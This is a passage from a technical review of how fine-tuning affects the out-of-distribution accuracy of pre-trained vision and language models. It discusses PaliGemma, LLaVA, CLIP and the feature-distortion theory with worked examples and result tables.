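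The answer also depends on what "included the task" means. A model has less to learn from fine-tuning if it was pre-trained on the same kind of task with other data, or on the same examples that fine-tuning will use. If the pre-training data instead contained material like the OOD test set, such as sketches, the model starts with a higher zero-shot score on sketches, which fine-tuning could then lower. But the sketches don't make the photographs used for fine-tuning any more familiar.

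### What PaliGemma had practised

Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on VQAv2 raised PaliGemma's accuracy on all nine shifted test sets. Their DiGraP paper stresses that this happened "even when PaliGemma is pre-trained on VQA tasks". PaliGemma's pre-training included tasks in the VQA format, but not the VQAv2 dataset itself.

*PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a main pre-training stage of one billion examples, in which all the weights could change. The tasks included writing captions, transcribing text in images, detecting and outlining objects, and two kinds of question answering. One kind used machine-generated questions about web images, in 35 languages with English answers. The other used simple questions about which objects are in a photograph, whether a particular object is there, and how many there are.

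PaliGemma's pre-training mixture did not include VQAv2. Beyer and colleagues left out every dataset they later used for fine-tuning and removed near-duplicates of those datasets' images. The excluded datasets include VQAv2, GQA, TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA, so the exclusion covers both of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning sets and all three far test sets. PaliGemma had therefore been trained to answer questions about images, but not on these questions or images. The experiment can't show what happens when pre-training includes the fine-tuning examples themselves.

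The zero-shot score may also understate what PaliGemma could do. In pre-training, every question followed the prefix "answer en", which set the answer language to English. Huang and colleagues used Google's *paligemma-3b-pt-224* checkpoint, whose model card describes such checkpoints as "not designed to be used directly". They don't state whether their zero-shot prompt included the prefix. Omitting it might not matter much, since Beyer and colleagues found that pre-training without prefixes made no difference to how well the model predicted answers to questions, but a model pre-trained with the prefix could still do worse without it.

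Beyer and colleagues expected fine-tuning mainly to help the model recognise which of its skills a task needs and answer in the right form. Their results with small datasets fit this. With 256 examples, the model scored within 20% of its full-dataset score on most tasks, although this is the best result over several settings and random seeds.

Another check is how much of the possible gain on the far sets came from training on VQAv2 alone. The last column shows Beyer and colleagues' scores after fine-tuning all the weights on each dataset's own training questions, at the same image resolution.

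| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned on VQAv2 | Fine-tuned on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 14.9 | 42.1 | 55.5 |
| OK-VQA | 28.6 | 48.3 | 63.5 |
| VizWiz | 16.8 | 22.9 | 73.7 |

Training on VQAv2 closed about two thirds of the gap on TextVQA, more than half on OK-VQA and about a tenth on VizWiz. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different fine-tuning methods and partly different test questions. Still, the TextVQA result makes sense if PaliGemma could already read text in images and mostly needed to learn to use that skill in an answer. In VizWiz, the correct answer is often that the question is unanswerable, which VQAv2 training would hardly teach.

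Pre-training clearly helped PaliGemma learn new tasks. Beyer and colleagues tried different lengths of the main pre-training stage, and scores after fine-tuning were worst when they skipped it and directly combined the separately trained image and language models. But skipping the stage removed all of its tasks at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of question answering. The scores also measure accuracy on each fine-tuning task, not OOD accuracy.

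### What LLaVA had practised

LLaVA's training covered questions about everyday photographs but not VQAv2's short answers. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained it in two stages. They first trained only the layer connecting the image encoder to the language model, using 595,000 captioned web images. They then trained that layer and the language model on 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that required reasoning.

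GPT-4 wrote the second set from human-written captions and lists of the objects and their positions, without access to the images. The photographs came from COCO, which also supplied VQAv2's images, so the two datasets may share some pictures. But the second set's answers are full sentences, such as "The image features a black sport utility vehicle".

The next version, LLaVA-1.5, did train on VQAv2, and Liu and colleagues report that its 7-billion-weight model scored 78.5% there. Huang and colleagues report 3.3% for zero-shot LLaVA-7B, so they almost certainly used the original model, which is also the one they cite.

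Adding VQAv2 to LLaVA's training raised its score on MME, a separate set of yes/no questions about images, from 809.6 to 1,197.0. Adding an instruction to answer briefly raised it further, to 1,323.8. Some of this gain may come from correcting the original model's tendency to answer "yes". On MM-Vet, which tests more natural conversation, adding VQAv2 raised the score only from 25.5 to 27.7, and adding the instruction then lowered it to 26.3.

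Testing LLaVA-1.5 on the nine shifted sets before and after fine-tuning it again on VQAv2 would show what happens when earlier training already included the same examples. Huang and colleagues' experiments can't show this because they used the original LLaVA.

### Controlling the amount of practice

Jain and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training data by generating all of it. They trained small language models on strings of letters produced by a formal grammar, each with a label for its task, such as counting how often the letter *a* occurs. This training covered five families of counting and indexing tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count only *b*.

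The experiment varied how often the models had counted *b* in pre-training:

| Practice at counting *b* | Share of counting tasks on *a* | Share on *b* | Share on *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| High | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The fine-tuning data also contained a shortcut. Depending on the run, some or all of the strings had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer for those strings by counting the *a*s and adding one. The OOD test used strings without this pattern, where the shortcut gives wrong answers.

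Models with little pre-training on counting *b* tended to use the shortcut. They did well on strings that followed the pattern and badly on the others, unless some training strings lacked the pattern and the learning rate was high enough. Models with more pre-training on counting *b* learned to count it properly even when most training strings followed the pattern, as long as some did not.

Accuracy at the old skill, counting *a*, also fell less during fine-tuning in the high-practice models than in the low-practice ones, where it fell quickly, especially when the shortcut was common. Jain and colleagues' explanation is that a model with little ability to count *b* adapts its ability to count *a*. A model that can already count *b* to some extent strengthens that ability and leaves the other one alone.

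These results favour the prediction that familiarity reduces harm, but they don't fully test the opposite prediction. Even with more practice, the models were not very accurate at counting *b* before fine-tuning, so they had little OOD accuracy to lose on that task, whereas CLIP starts at 78% on ImageNet-R. Losing a shortcut is also a different kind of shift from going from photographs to paintings.

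### How quickly the old skill returned

The low-practice models kept some ability to count *a*. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of their accuracy at counting *a* and lowered their accuracy at counting *b*. Jain and colleagues call the small change added by fine-tuning a "wrapper" around the original skill. Linear classifiers they trained on the models' internal activity could also usually still recover the number of *a*s.

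The deletion result is a little less striking than it sounds, because the researchers chose the neurons by searching for those whose removal most improved counting *a*, so the search used information about the old task. Still, such a small change would not have restored the skill if the model had needed to relearn everything.

Jain and colleagues then trained the models to count *a* again. After 10,000 updates of fine-tuning on *b*, models with more practice at *b* recovered the skill in roughly 100 to 1,000 updates, while the low-practice models needed about 3,000. For comparison, a model that had learned to count *b* in pre-training needed 4,500 updates to learn to count *a*, and managed it only at the higher learning rate. The models with more practice therefore needed far fewer updates than this comparison model, but the low-practice models needed only about a third fewer.

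They repeated part of this with models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. After 30 updates, 44% to 88% of the models' stories had a twist, compared with 31% for a model whose pre-training contained no twists. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on about 16 stories. The first fine-tuning had also left twists in as many as 69% of the stories in one version, so there was little to recover in that case.

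Fast recovery matters less to someone who uses the fine-tuned model without retraining it, because the low-practice models gave wrong counts until they were retrained. Jain and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities also depends on the learning rate. They used rates 10 and 100 times lower than in pre-training, and the higher of the two sometimes reduced how much information about *a* remained.

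### The same data can still give different results

An experiment on larger language models suggests that the contents of pre-training don't determine the outcome. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested intermediate versions of OLMo3, whose developers released its training data and checkpoints. One prompt shows a few sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8. The 32-billion-weight model got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pre-training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady throughout.

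Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well on tests like this, taken after 4.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, and one that did badly, taken after 4.9 trillion. They gave both the same mathematics fine-tuning, following Ren and colleagues' recipe of making several passes over good solutions. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA's science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

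The later checkpoint had trained on everything the earlier one had, plus another 0.4 trillion tokens from the same random mixture, so missing data can't explain its lower score. Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods and shallow patterns compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent data affects which of them dominates at a given moment.

The two checkpoints were chosen because they were unusually different, so a typical pair would probably differ less. The GPQA scores were also measured only after fine-tuning, so they don't show whether it raised or lowered accuracy. In a separate test, identical fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely.

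### When pre-training data resemble the test set

A different problem is that CLIP was trained on web images, so sketches and paintings may not have been new to it. Exact copies are probably a small part of this problem. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's pre-training data for near-duplicates of test images and found a median overlap of 2.2% across 35 datasets, which rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But a model can benefit from training on thousands of sketches of lemons even if the test sketch isn't among them.

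In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP does well on OOD data mainly because its training set contains close matches to the test images. They removed images from LAION that were more similar to the usual OOD test images than ImageNet's training images are, so that CLIP would have no closer matches than an ordinary ImageNet classifier does. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images. Accuracy fell on some of the test sets but remained high overall, so close matches can't be the main reason for CLIP's good OOD results.

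Their later paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed whole styles from the training data and reached a less favourable conclusion. The researchers divided LAION images into natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP models on each set. They found that a significant part of CLIP's accuracy on renditions depended on having renditions in its training data.

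The two results are compatible because removing the closest matches to each test image still leaves many other drawings and paintings, from which a model can learn what drawn objects look like. The later experiment removed the style itself, so it better tests whether zero-shot CLIP can handle a style it has never trained on. It suggests that CLIP is much worse at this than its usual scores imply.

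ImageNet-R is OOD relative to the ImageNet photographs, but probably not relative to CLIP's pre-training data. When fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 12 points, CLIP may be losing something it learned directly from renditions, which is closer to forgetting than to a failure to generalise. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to classify paintings. But if CLIP did learn from renditions in pre-training, its zero-shot score is a poor measure of how well a model handles unfamiliar data, and a fine-tuned model that scores lower may still generalise well from what it learned in fine-tuning.

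Both papers concern zero-shot accuracy. Fine-tuning the models trained only on natural photographs would show whether ImageNet training still lowers accuracy on renditions when there is less knowledge of renditions to lose.

### Which combinations have evidence?

The table sorts the main cases by whether earlier training included the task and whether OOD accuracy rose or fell. We count the task as included if earlier training covered the same kind of task, even if the examples were different.

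| | OOD accuracy rose | OOD accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training included the task | JFT ViT-H on ImageNet; PaliGemma on VQAv2; Jain and colleagues' models with more practice | CLIP on ImageNet; ImageNet-trained LAION-2B model on ImageNet variants |
| It included little or none of the task | CLIP on satellite images and wildlife photographs | No clear case |

The top row shows that the result doesn't depend only on whether a model has already learned the task. In ImageNet-RIB, two models had both learned ImageNet's classes before Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned them on one ImageNet variant at a time. With the same settings, the model pre-trained on ImageNet alone improved slightly on the other variants, while the LAION-2B model lost 38.1 points. What else the models had learned and how well the training settings suited them must have mattered more than whether they had already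 learned the task.

The bottom-left entry is uncertain. CLIP's pre-training data is private, so the main reason to think it contained few labelled satellite or camera-trap images is that zero-shot accuracy on them is low. It is then partly circular to find that unfamiliar tasks have the most room to improve, because low accuracy is also what identified them as unfamiliar.

The empty cell may be hard to fill for a similar reason, since a model that can't do a task has little accuracy to lose. A convincing example would be a model that does well at a task it wasn't trained on, perhaps by following written instructions, and then gets worse on altered versions after fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues' navigation model, whose accuracy fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, comes close, but its starting checkpoint had already had some fine-tuning on the original task, so it belongs in the top right cell.

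A direct test would pre-train two copies of one model, leave the target task out of one copy's data, and measure OOD accuracy before and after identical fine-tuning. For PaliGemma, this need not take very much compute. Beyer and colleagues ran most of their comparisons with a tenth of the full pre-training, and the full main stage took just under three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips.

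## Does fine-tuning distort pre-trained features, and does that cause the loss?

Fine-tuning distorts pre-trained features in some image models, and this probably explains part of why it does worse than linear probing on OOD data. Distortion is a weaker explanation for why fine-tuned CLIP models fall below their zero-shot accuracy. In one team's experiments, linear probes lost more OOD accuracy than fully fine-tuned CLIP models, even though linear probing freezes the features and so can't distort them.

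Kumar and colleagues proposed the feature distortion theory. Full fine-tuning updates the final layer and the features below it together, using only ID data. This changes the features of ID inputs more than those of OOD inputs. The final layer adapts to the changed features, so it no longer fits the features of OOD inputs.

### The linear model

Kumar and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with two linear layers, which predicts a number instead of a class:

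f(x) = vᵀBx

The input x is a list of d numbers. The matrix B turns it into k features, and the final layer v combines those into one prediction.

The theory assumes that the true answers come from a network of the same form, y = v\*ᵀB\*x, for both ID and OOD inputs. It also assumes that pre-training has found good features, meaning that its matrix B₀ is close to B\* (up to a rotation). In the theory, the ID inputs all lie in a subspace S, which might have 5,000 of the 10,000 dimensions. The shift is large, meaning that OOD inputs also vary in directions outside S, and v starts at zero or at random, as it usually does when a task has new classes.

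Let each row of X be a training input, and let r list the errors, prediction minus answer. The gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

2 v rᵀX

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then Xu = 0, so the gradient doesn't change Bu, and the features in that direction keep their pre-trained values. Features in the directions that ID data contain do change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

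### A worked example

Suppose the true function is y = x₁ + x₂. The network has a single feature, b·x, which already equals y because b = (1, 1). The final layer is one number, v = 0.2, and the only training example is x = (1, 0) with y = 1.

The prediction for that example is vb₁. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

dv/dt = 2(1 − vb₁) b₁

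db₁/dt = 2(1 − vb₁) v

The other weight, b₂, stays at 1 because x₂ is zero in the training example. The two rates imply that v² and b₁² grow equally fast, so v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of 0.04 − 1 = −0.96. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, and the only positive values that satisfy both equations are b₁ = 1.26 and v = 0.79.

On the OOD input (0, 1), the fine-tuned network predicts vb₂ = 0.79, but the true answer is 1. A linear probe keeps b fixed and moves v to 1, which gives the right answer for every input.

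Stopping early would not help. The OOD prediction always equals v, which rises from 0.2 to 0.79 during training. For v to reach 1, b₁ would have to be 1.4, and the network would then predict 1.4 for the training example. So the network gets at least one of the two inputs wrong at every point in training.

Fine-tuning improved the OOD prediction from 0.2 to 0.79, though it still did worse than a linear probe. The example therefore doesn't show a model losing an ability it had before.

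### The theorem

Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives a minimum OOD error for the general case, which holds at every moment of fine-tuning:

√(OOD error) ≥ √σ × [ (c / √k) × min(φ, φ² / ‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here ε is the distance between the pre-trained features and the ideal ones, and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the vector of true input weights, w\* = B\*ᵀv\*. The number σ is small if OOD inputs hardly vary in some direction. The number c, a cosine between 0 and 1, is large if all the features depend strongly on directions missing from the ID data. Finally, φ measures how badly the final layer starts out:

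φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|

The proof follows the same reasoning as the example. Features outside S never change, so the network can be right about them only if v gets close to v\*. But v and B change together, because vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant. If v changes a lot, the features inside S must change too, and the network then makes errors on those inputs.

A linear probe has no OOD error if the pre-trained features are perfect. As the features get closer to perfect, the ratio of the probe's OOD error to fine-tuning's approaches zero. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has lower ID error than the probe, because it can adjust the features to fit the data and the probe can't.

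We learn little from the theorem about a model that starts with a good final layer. If v₀ = v\*, then φ = 0 and the bound is zero or negative, so it rules nothing out. A large ε has the same effect. This matters for CLIP, because Wortsman and colleagues started with a final layer of caption vectors that already classified most ImageNet photographs correctly, and their model still lost accuracy on most of the shifted sets.

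### Training the final layer first

If a badly initialised final layer causes the distortion, one remedy is to train the final layer first and then all the weights. Kumar and colleagues call this LP-FT, for linear probing then fine-tuning. In the worked example, linear probing moves v to 1. The training error is then zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the OOD prediction stays correct.

The proof for LP-FT covers only the easy case where the pre-trained features are perfect, so fine-tuning has nothing left to correct after linear probing. Errors remain at that stage if the features are imperfect.

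*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) gives two reasons why LP-FT changes the features less. Predictions are already more accurate after probing, so there is less error to drive changes. Probing also makes the final layer's weights larger, so the same change in the features has a bigger effect on the output, and the features don't need to change as much.

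### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues then compared the three methods on real images. The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Pre-trained model | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another set of photographs | MoCo-v2 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | MoCo-v2 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30, 30 broad classes | Other subtypes of each class | MoCo-v2 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
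| Living-17, 17 kinds of animal | Other subtypes, such as polar bears instead of black bears | MoCo-v2 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | MoCo trained on satellite images | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, paintings and clip art | CLIP ResNet-50 | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet | Average of V2, R, Sketch and A | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
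| Average of all ten | | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate than linear probing on ID data but 7 points less accurate on OOD data. LP-FT was more accurate than full fine-tuning on both, by 1 point on ID data and 10 points on OOD data.

None of these comparisons includes a zero-shot model, so the 7-point gap doesn't show that fine-tuning lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues' scores provide a rough baseline for the ImageNet row. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 59.4% on the same four test sets, well above full fine-tuning, slightly above linear probing and slightly below LP-FT.

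The average also depends heavily on CLIP. Linear probing beat full fine-tuning by an average of 13 points on the five shifts where the model started from CLIP, compared with about 1 point on the five where it started from MoCo. The two groups involve different tasks, but Kumar and colleagues also compared several models on the same task, Living-17, where the gap was 4 points with MoCo-v2, 6 with CLIP ViT-B/16 and 11 with CLIP ResNet-50.

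Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP models were also unusually weak. Their fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16 averaged 48.1% accuracy on the four ImageNet shifts, compared with 54.9% in Wortsman and colleagues' run and 57.1% in Nam and colleagues'. On DomainNet, where the OOD gap was largest, full fine-tuning did worse than the probe even on new sketches, the type of image used for training (84.5% vs. 89.4%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images was too small. Some of the 24-point OOD gap on DomainNet may therefore come from fine-tuning that worked poorly in general.

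Better stopping times and learning rates did not remove the gap. When Kumar and colleagues chose each method's settings using the OOD test data, which nobody could do in practice, OOD accuracy rose to 61.3% for full fine-tuning and 67.1% for linear probing. The ranking changed only on FMoW, where full fine-tuning became the more accurate method.

They also tested the theory's condition that the pre-trained features must be good by replacing MoCo-v2 on Living-17 with a MoCo-v1 model that was about 10 points less accurate on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning then reached 71% accuracy on OOD data, compared with 66% for linear probing. The theory predicts this result, as well as fine-tuning's higher accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles the training data.

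### Evidence that the features matter

More direct evidence comes from methods that limit changes to the features. Kumar and colleagues tried several on Living-17, starting from MoCo-v2:

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.7 |
| Penalty on moving the encoder's weights | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| Final layer learns ten times as fast | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| Frozen encoder plus a second, trainable network of the same size | 95.5 | 81.0 |
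| Linear probing | 96.5 | 82.2 |
| LP-FT | 97.8 | 82.6 |

All of them improved on full fine-tuning by at least 2 points. The same thing happens in the worked example. If v learns ten times as fast as b, it ends at 0.96 instead of 0.79, because the final layer fits the training example before the feature has moved far.

Better ID accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement. Kumar and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, tested on STL, and compared checkpoints with the same ID accuracy, 97.2%. LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and full fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

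They also measured distortion as the distance between an image's features before and after training. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. LP-FT moved both by about 0.001. Across five datasets and the two methods, ID features moved further than OOD features in nine of ten comparisons.

These distances fit the theory loosely at best. ID features moved further than OOD features, as the theory predicts, but the difference is small. In the linear model, features in directions missing from the ID data don't move at all, whereas here the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID features. The figure was 85% on Entity-30 and 77% on DomainNet. On FMoW, the one exception, OOD features moved further than ID features, yet linear probing still had the higher OOD accuracy in the main comparison.

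### Feature changes in CLIP

Nam and colleagues repeated the measurement with three sizes of CLIP vision transformer and got a different result. After fine-tuning on DomainNet photographs, the features of paintings, sketches and other styles had moved further than those of photographs. On ImageNet, features moved about as far for the original test set as for the shifted ones.

They suggest that two of the theory's assumptions may not hold: that the network is linear, and that the OOD data lie in directions absent from the ID data. That seems plausible. A sketch of a dog and a photograph of one pass through the same weights and share many shapes, so an update made for the photograph will usually change the sketch's features too.

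Distance alone can't rule out distortion, though, because the features of photographs and sketches could move equally far in different directions and no longer match. The measurement is evidence against the prediction that ID features move more, but changes to the encoder could still lower OOD accuracy.

The accuracy scores are a bigger problem for the theory. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, over the four shifted test sets in each experiment. The two fine-tuning columns differ in whether the final layer started from caption vectors or zeros.

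| Model | Fine-tuned on | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned from captions | Fine-tuned from zeros | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | DomainNet photographs | 52.4 | 49.8 | 47.3 | 42.0 | 41.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | DomainNet photographs | 58.3 | 54.7 | 53.0 | 47.5 | 46.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DomainNet photographs | 66.3 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 55.9 | 54.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 49.6 | 47.4 | 45.6 | 45.0 | 44.9 |
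| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 59.3 | 57.1 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 71.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 67.4 | 64.5 |

The ranking is the same in every row. On DomainNet, the ViT-B/16 probe scored 10.8 points below the zero-shot model. The two models have identical encoders and differ only in the final layer, so that layer must account for the whole loss. Full fine-tuning, which changed the encoder, lost only 3.6 points.

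LP-FT reduced the movement of CLIP's features, as Kumar and colleagues would expect, but it had the lowest OOD accuracy in every row, so less distortion did not come with better accuracy here.

Across the two fine-tuning columns, starting the final layer from captions instead of zeros recovered between a tenth and a half of the loss, depending on the row. This supports the theory's claim that a bad starting point does damage. But most of the loss usually remained, so something else must cause the rest.

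These results don't rule out changes to the encoder as a cause of some of the loss. In Wortsman and colleagues' runs, linear probing lost much less accuracy than full fine-tuning did, so their probe results support the theory much better than Nam and colleagues' do. LP-FT's accuracy varies even more between papers. For ViT-B/16 on the same four ImageNet shifts, it averaged 60.6% in Kumar and colleagues' experiment and 53.3% in Nam and colleagues'.

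### How a linear probe can do worse

A small change to the worked example reproduces Nam and colleagues' ranking. The feature is now slightly wrong for ID inputs, with b = (0.8, 1), and the final layer starts at v = 1, like a good zero-shot classifier. The truth and the training example stay the same.

| Method | b₁ | v | Prediction for (1, 0), ID | Prediction for (0, 1), OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
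| Zero-shot | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| LP-FT | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The correct answer is 1 in both cases. The probe can fix the ID error only by changing v, which also affects the OOD prediction. Full fine-tuning makes part of the correction in b₁, which the OOD input doesn't use, so it harms the OOD prediction less. LP-FT keeps the probe's weights because the training error is already zero when fine-tuning starts.

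In this version, both methods make the OOD prediction worse than it was at the start, and changing the feature limits the loss. The example doesn't prove that CLIP behaves this way, but it shows that "good features" is a stricter condition than it sounds, because a final layer fitted to ID data must also be right for OOD data. On DomainNet's other styles, CLIP's features (ViT-B/32) support 52.4% accuracy with caption vectors but only 42.0% with a final layer trained on photographs.

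### DomainNet with other models

Huang and colleagues' CLIP results on DomainNet, where linear probing also did worse than full fine-tuning, are not new evidence, because their scores for full fine-tuning, linear probing and LP-FT match Nam and colleagues' ViT-B/32 results in every style. Only one of the two papers reports a zero-shot score, 52.4%, but since the other scores match, it can serve as the baseline for both. Full fine-tuning therefore lowered CLIP's OOD accuracy by 2.6 points in this experiment.

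Their other DomainNet result uses a ResNet-50 that MoCo-v3 pre-trained on ImageNet. The set-up follows *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), and the comparison scores come from *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2023). All three experiments below use DomainNet, but they don't agree on which method is better:

| Source | Pre-trained model | Fine-tuned on | Linear probe, ID | Fine-tuning, ID | Linear probe, OOD | Fine-tuning, OOD | LP-FT, OOD |
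|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 | Sketches, 40 classes | 89.4 | 84.5 | 79.7 | 55.5 | 80.7 |
| Nam and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Photographs, 345 classes | 83.2 | 86.5 | 42.0 | 49.8 | 41.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | MoCo-v3 ResNet-50 | Photographs, 345 classes | 73.0 | 82.0 | 26.6 | 34.5 | 36.8 |

The assumption of good features probably fails for MoCo-v3. Kumar and colleagues warn that pre-training on ImageNet alone doesn't give high accuracy on DomainNet, so they would not necessarily expect linear probing to outperform full fine-tuning. The probe's ID accuracy was 9 points below full fine-tuning's, a sign that the frozen features lack much of what the task needs. LP-FT beat both methods, which also fits their account. The MoCo-v3 result falls outside the theorem's conditions, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

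Other MoCo-v3 results look similar. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) compared the two methods with a ViT-B/16 on several benchmarks that test models on unfamiliar kinds of images. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.8% on one benchmark, compared with 69.4% for the probe, and 78.4% on another, compared with 76.1% for the probe.

This explanation is less convincing for CLIP ViT-B/32, whose features are good enough for high zero-shot accuracy and whose probe came within about 3 points of full fine-tuning on ID data. On CIFAR-10, the MoCo-v2 probe was further behind on ID data, by 5.5 points, yet it did better than full fine-tuning on STL. So we can't reliably use ID accuracy to judge in advance whether features are good in the theory's sense. If we can only find out by seeing which method does better on OOD data, we can use the theory to explain results but not to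 predict them.

The two CLIP experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results are opposite. Kumar and colleagues trained on sketches and tested on photographs, among other styles, while Nam and colleagues did the reverse. CLIP was pre-trained on web images, which probably include far more photographs than sketches, so its frozen features may suit a test on photographs especially well. The linear probe trained on sketches classified 87.2% of photographs correctly, while the fully fine-tuned model classified 55.3% correctly. The experiments also used different networks, numbers of classes and initial weights for the final layer.

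### When the diagnosis goes untested

Researchers sometimes infer distortion from a drop in accuracy. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with linear probes for models that process brain-wave recordings. Full fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 conditions. EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, with an average loss of 5.1 points across all 24. CBraMod gained accuracy in 19 of 25, with an average gain of 5.9 points.

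The paper attributes EEGPT's losses to feature distortion because the largest drops occurred without the external adapter, which could otherwise have explained them. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 53.6% to 34.0%. The small datasets and randomly initialised final layer are consistent with Kumar and colleagues' account. But the experiments didn't test LP-FT or any other remedy, so they don't show whether a better starting point would have prevented the drops. Unsuitable training settings could also have caused them.

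*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) argues that distortion isn't enough to explain how linear probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT behave when tests also measure properties such as calibration. It adds simplicity bias, the tendency of a network to rely on the simplest pattern that fits its training data, as a further explanation. A probe can have this bias without changing any features, and the second stage of LP-FT then starts from a poor final layer. Modifying the probe to reduce the bias improved OOD accuracy.

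### Tasks that need new features

The original theorem is about keeping good features, but some tasks need features that pre-training didn't provide. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study this case with a network that isn't linear. It has to compute

y = Σᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

with m + 1 features wᵢ. Pre-training has found the first m, and fine-tuning has to find the last one.

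LP-FT doesn't fully solve this problem. During probing, the final layer learns the wrong weights for the old features to compensate for the missing feature. Fine-tuning then starts from those weights, and the old features can still change while the network learns the missing one.

Boursier and Flammarion instead let the final layer learn much faster than the features throughout training. In the limit, the final layer always has the best weights for the current features. If the unused feature also starts very small, it changes direction much faster than the others, so the network learns the new feature while the old ones stay in place. The number of examples this takes grows in proportion to d, the size of the input, and doesn't depend on how many features the network already has. Their proof assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so it doesn't show how well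 the network does on OOD data.

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita and colleagues (2026) also find that the relative sizes of the layers matter. They analyze diagonal linear networks, in which each input number has its own chain of weights. Starting the earlier layers at a smaller scale lets a network reuse its pre-trained features and refine them, which helps on tasks that need only some of those features. In the worked example, too, the starting sizes of v and b₁ fix v² − b₁², and so determine how much of the correction each makes.

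## Which other explanations fit both the losses and the gains?

No single explanation fits all the results. Replacing CLIP's training objective may cause part of its losses on ImageNet, but language models keep theirs during supervised fine-tuning and can still lose accuracy. Some fine-tuned classifiers can still distinguish the classes but score the correct ones too low, which a simple correction can largely fix. How much a model's predictions change on the new task helps predict how much it forgets, but not whether its OOD accuracy on that task will rise.

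### A different training objective

Ordinary fine-tuning drops CLIP's text encoder, adds a classifier to the image encoder and trains both with a loss that differs from the pre-training loss. According to the mismatched-objective explanation, this change damages what CLIP learned, so keeping the original loss should preserve more OOD accuracy.

Let f(I) be the vector for image I and g(T) the vector for caption T, both scaled to length one. For a batch of B pairs, CLIP's contrastive loss is, up to a constant factor,

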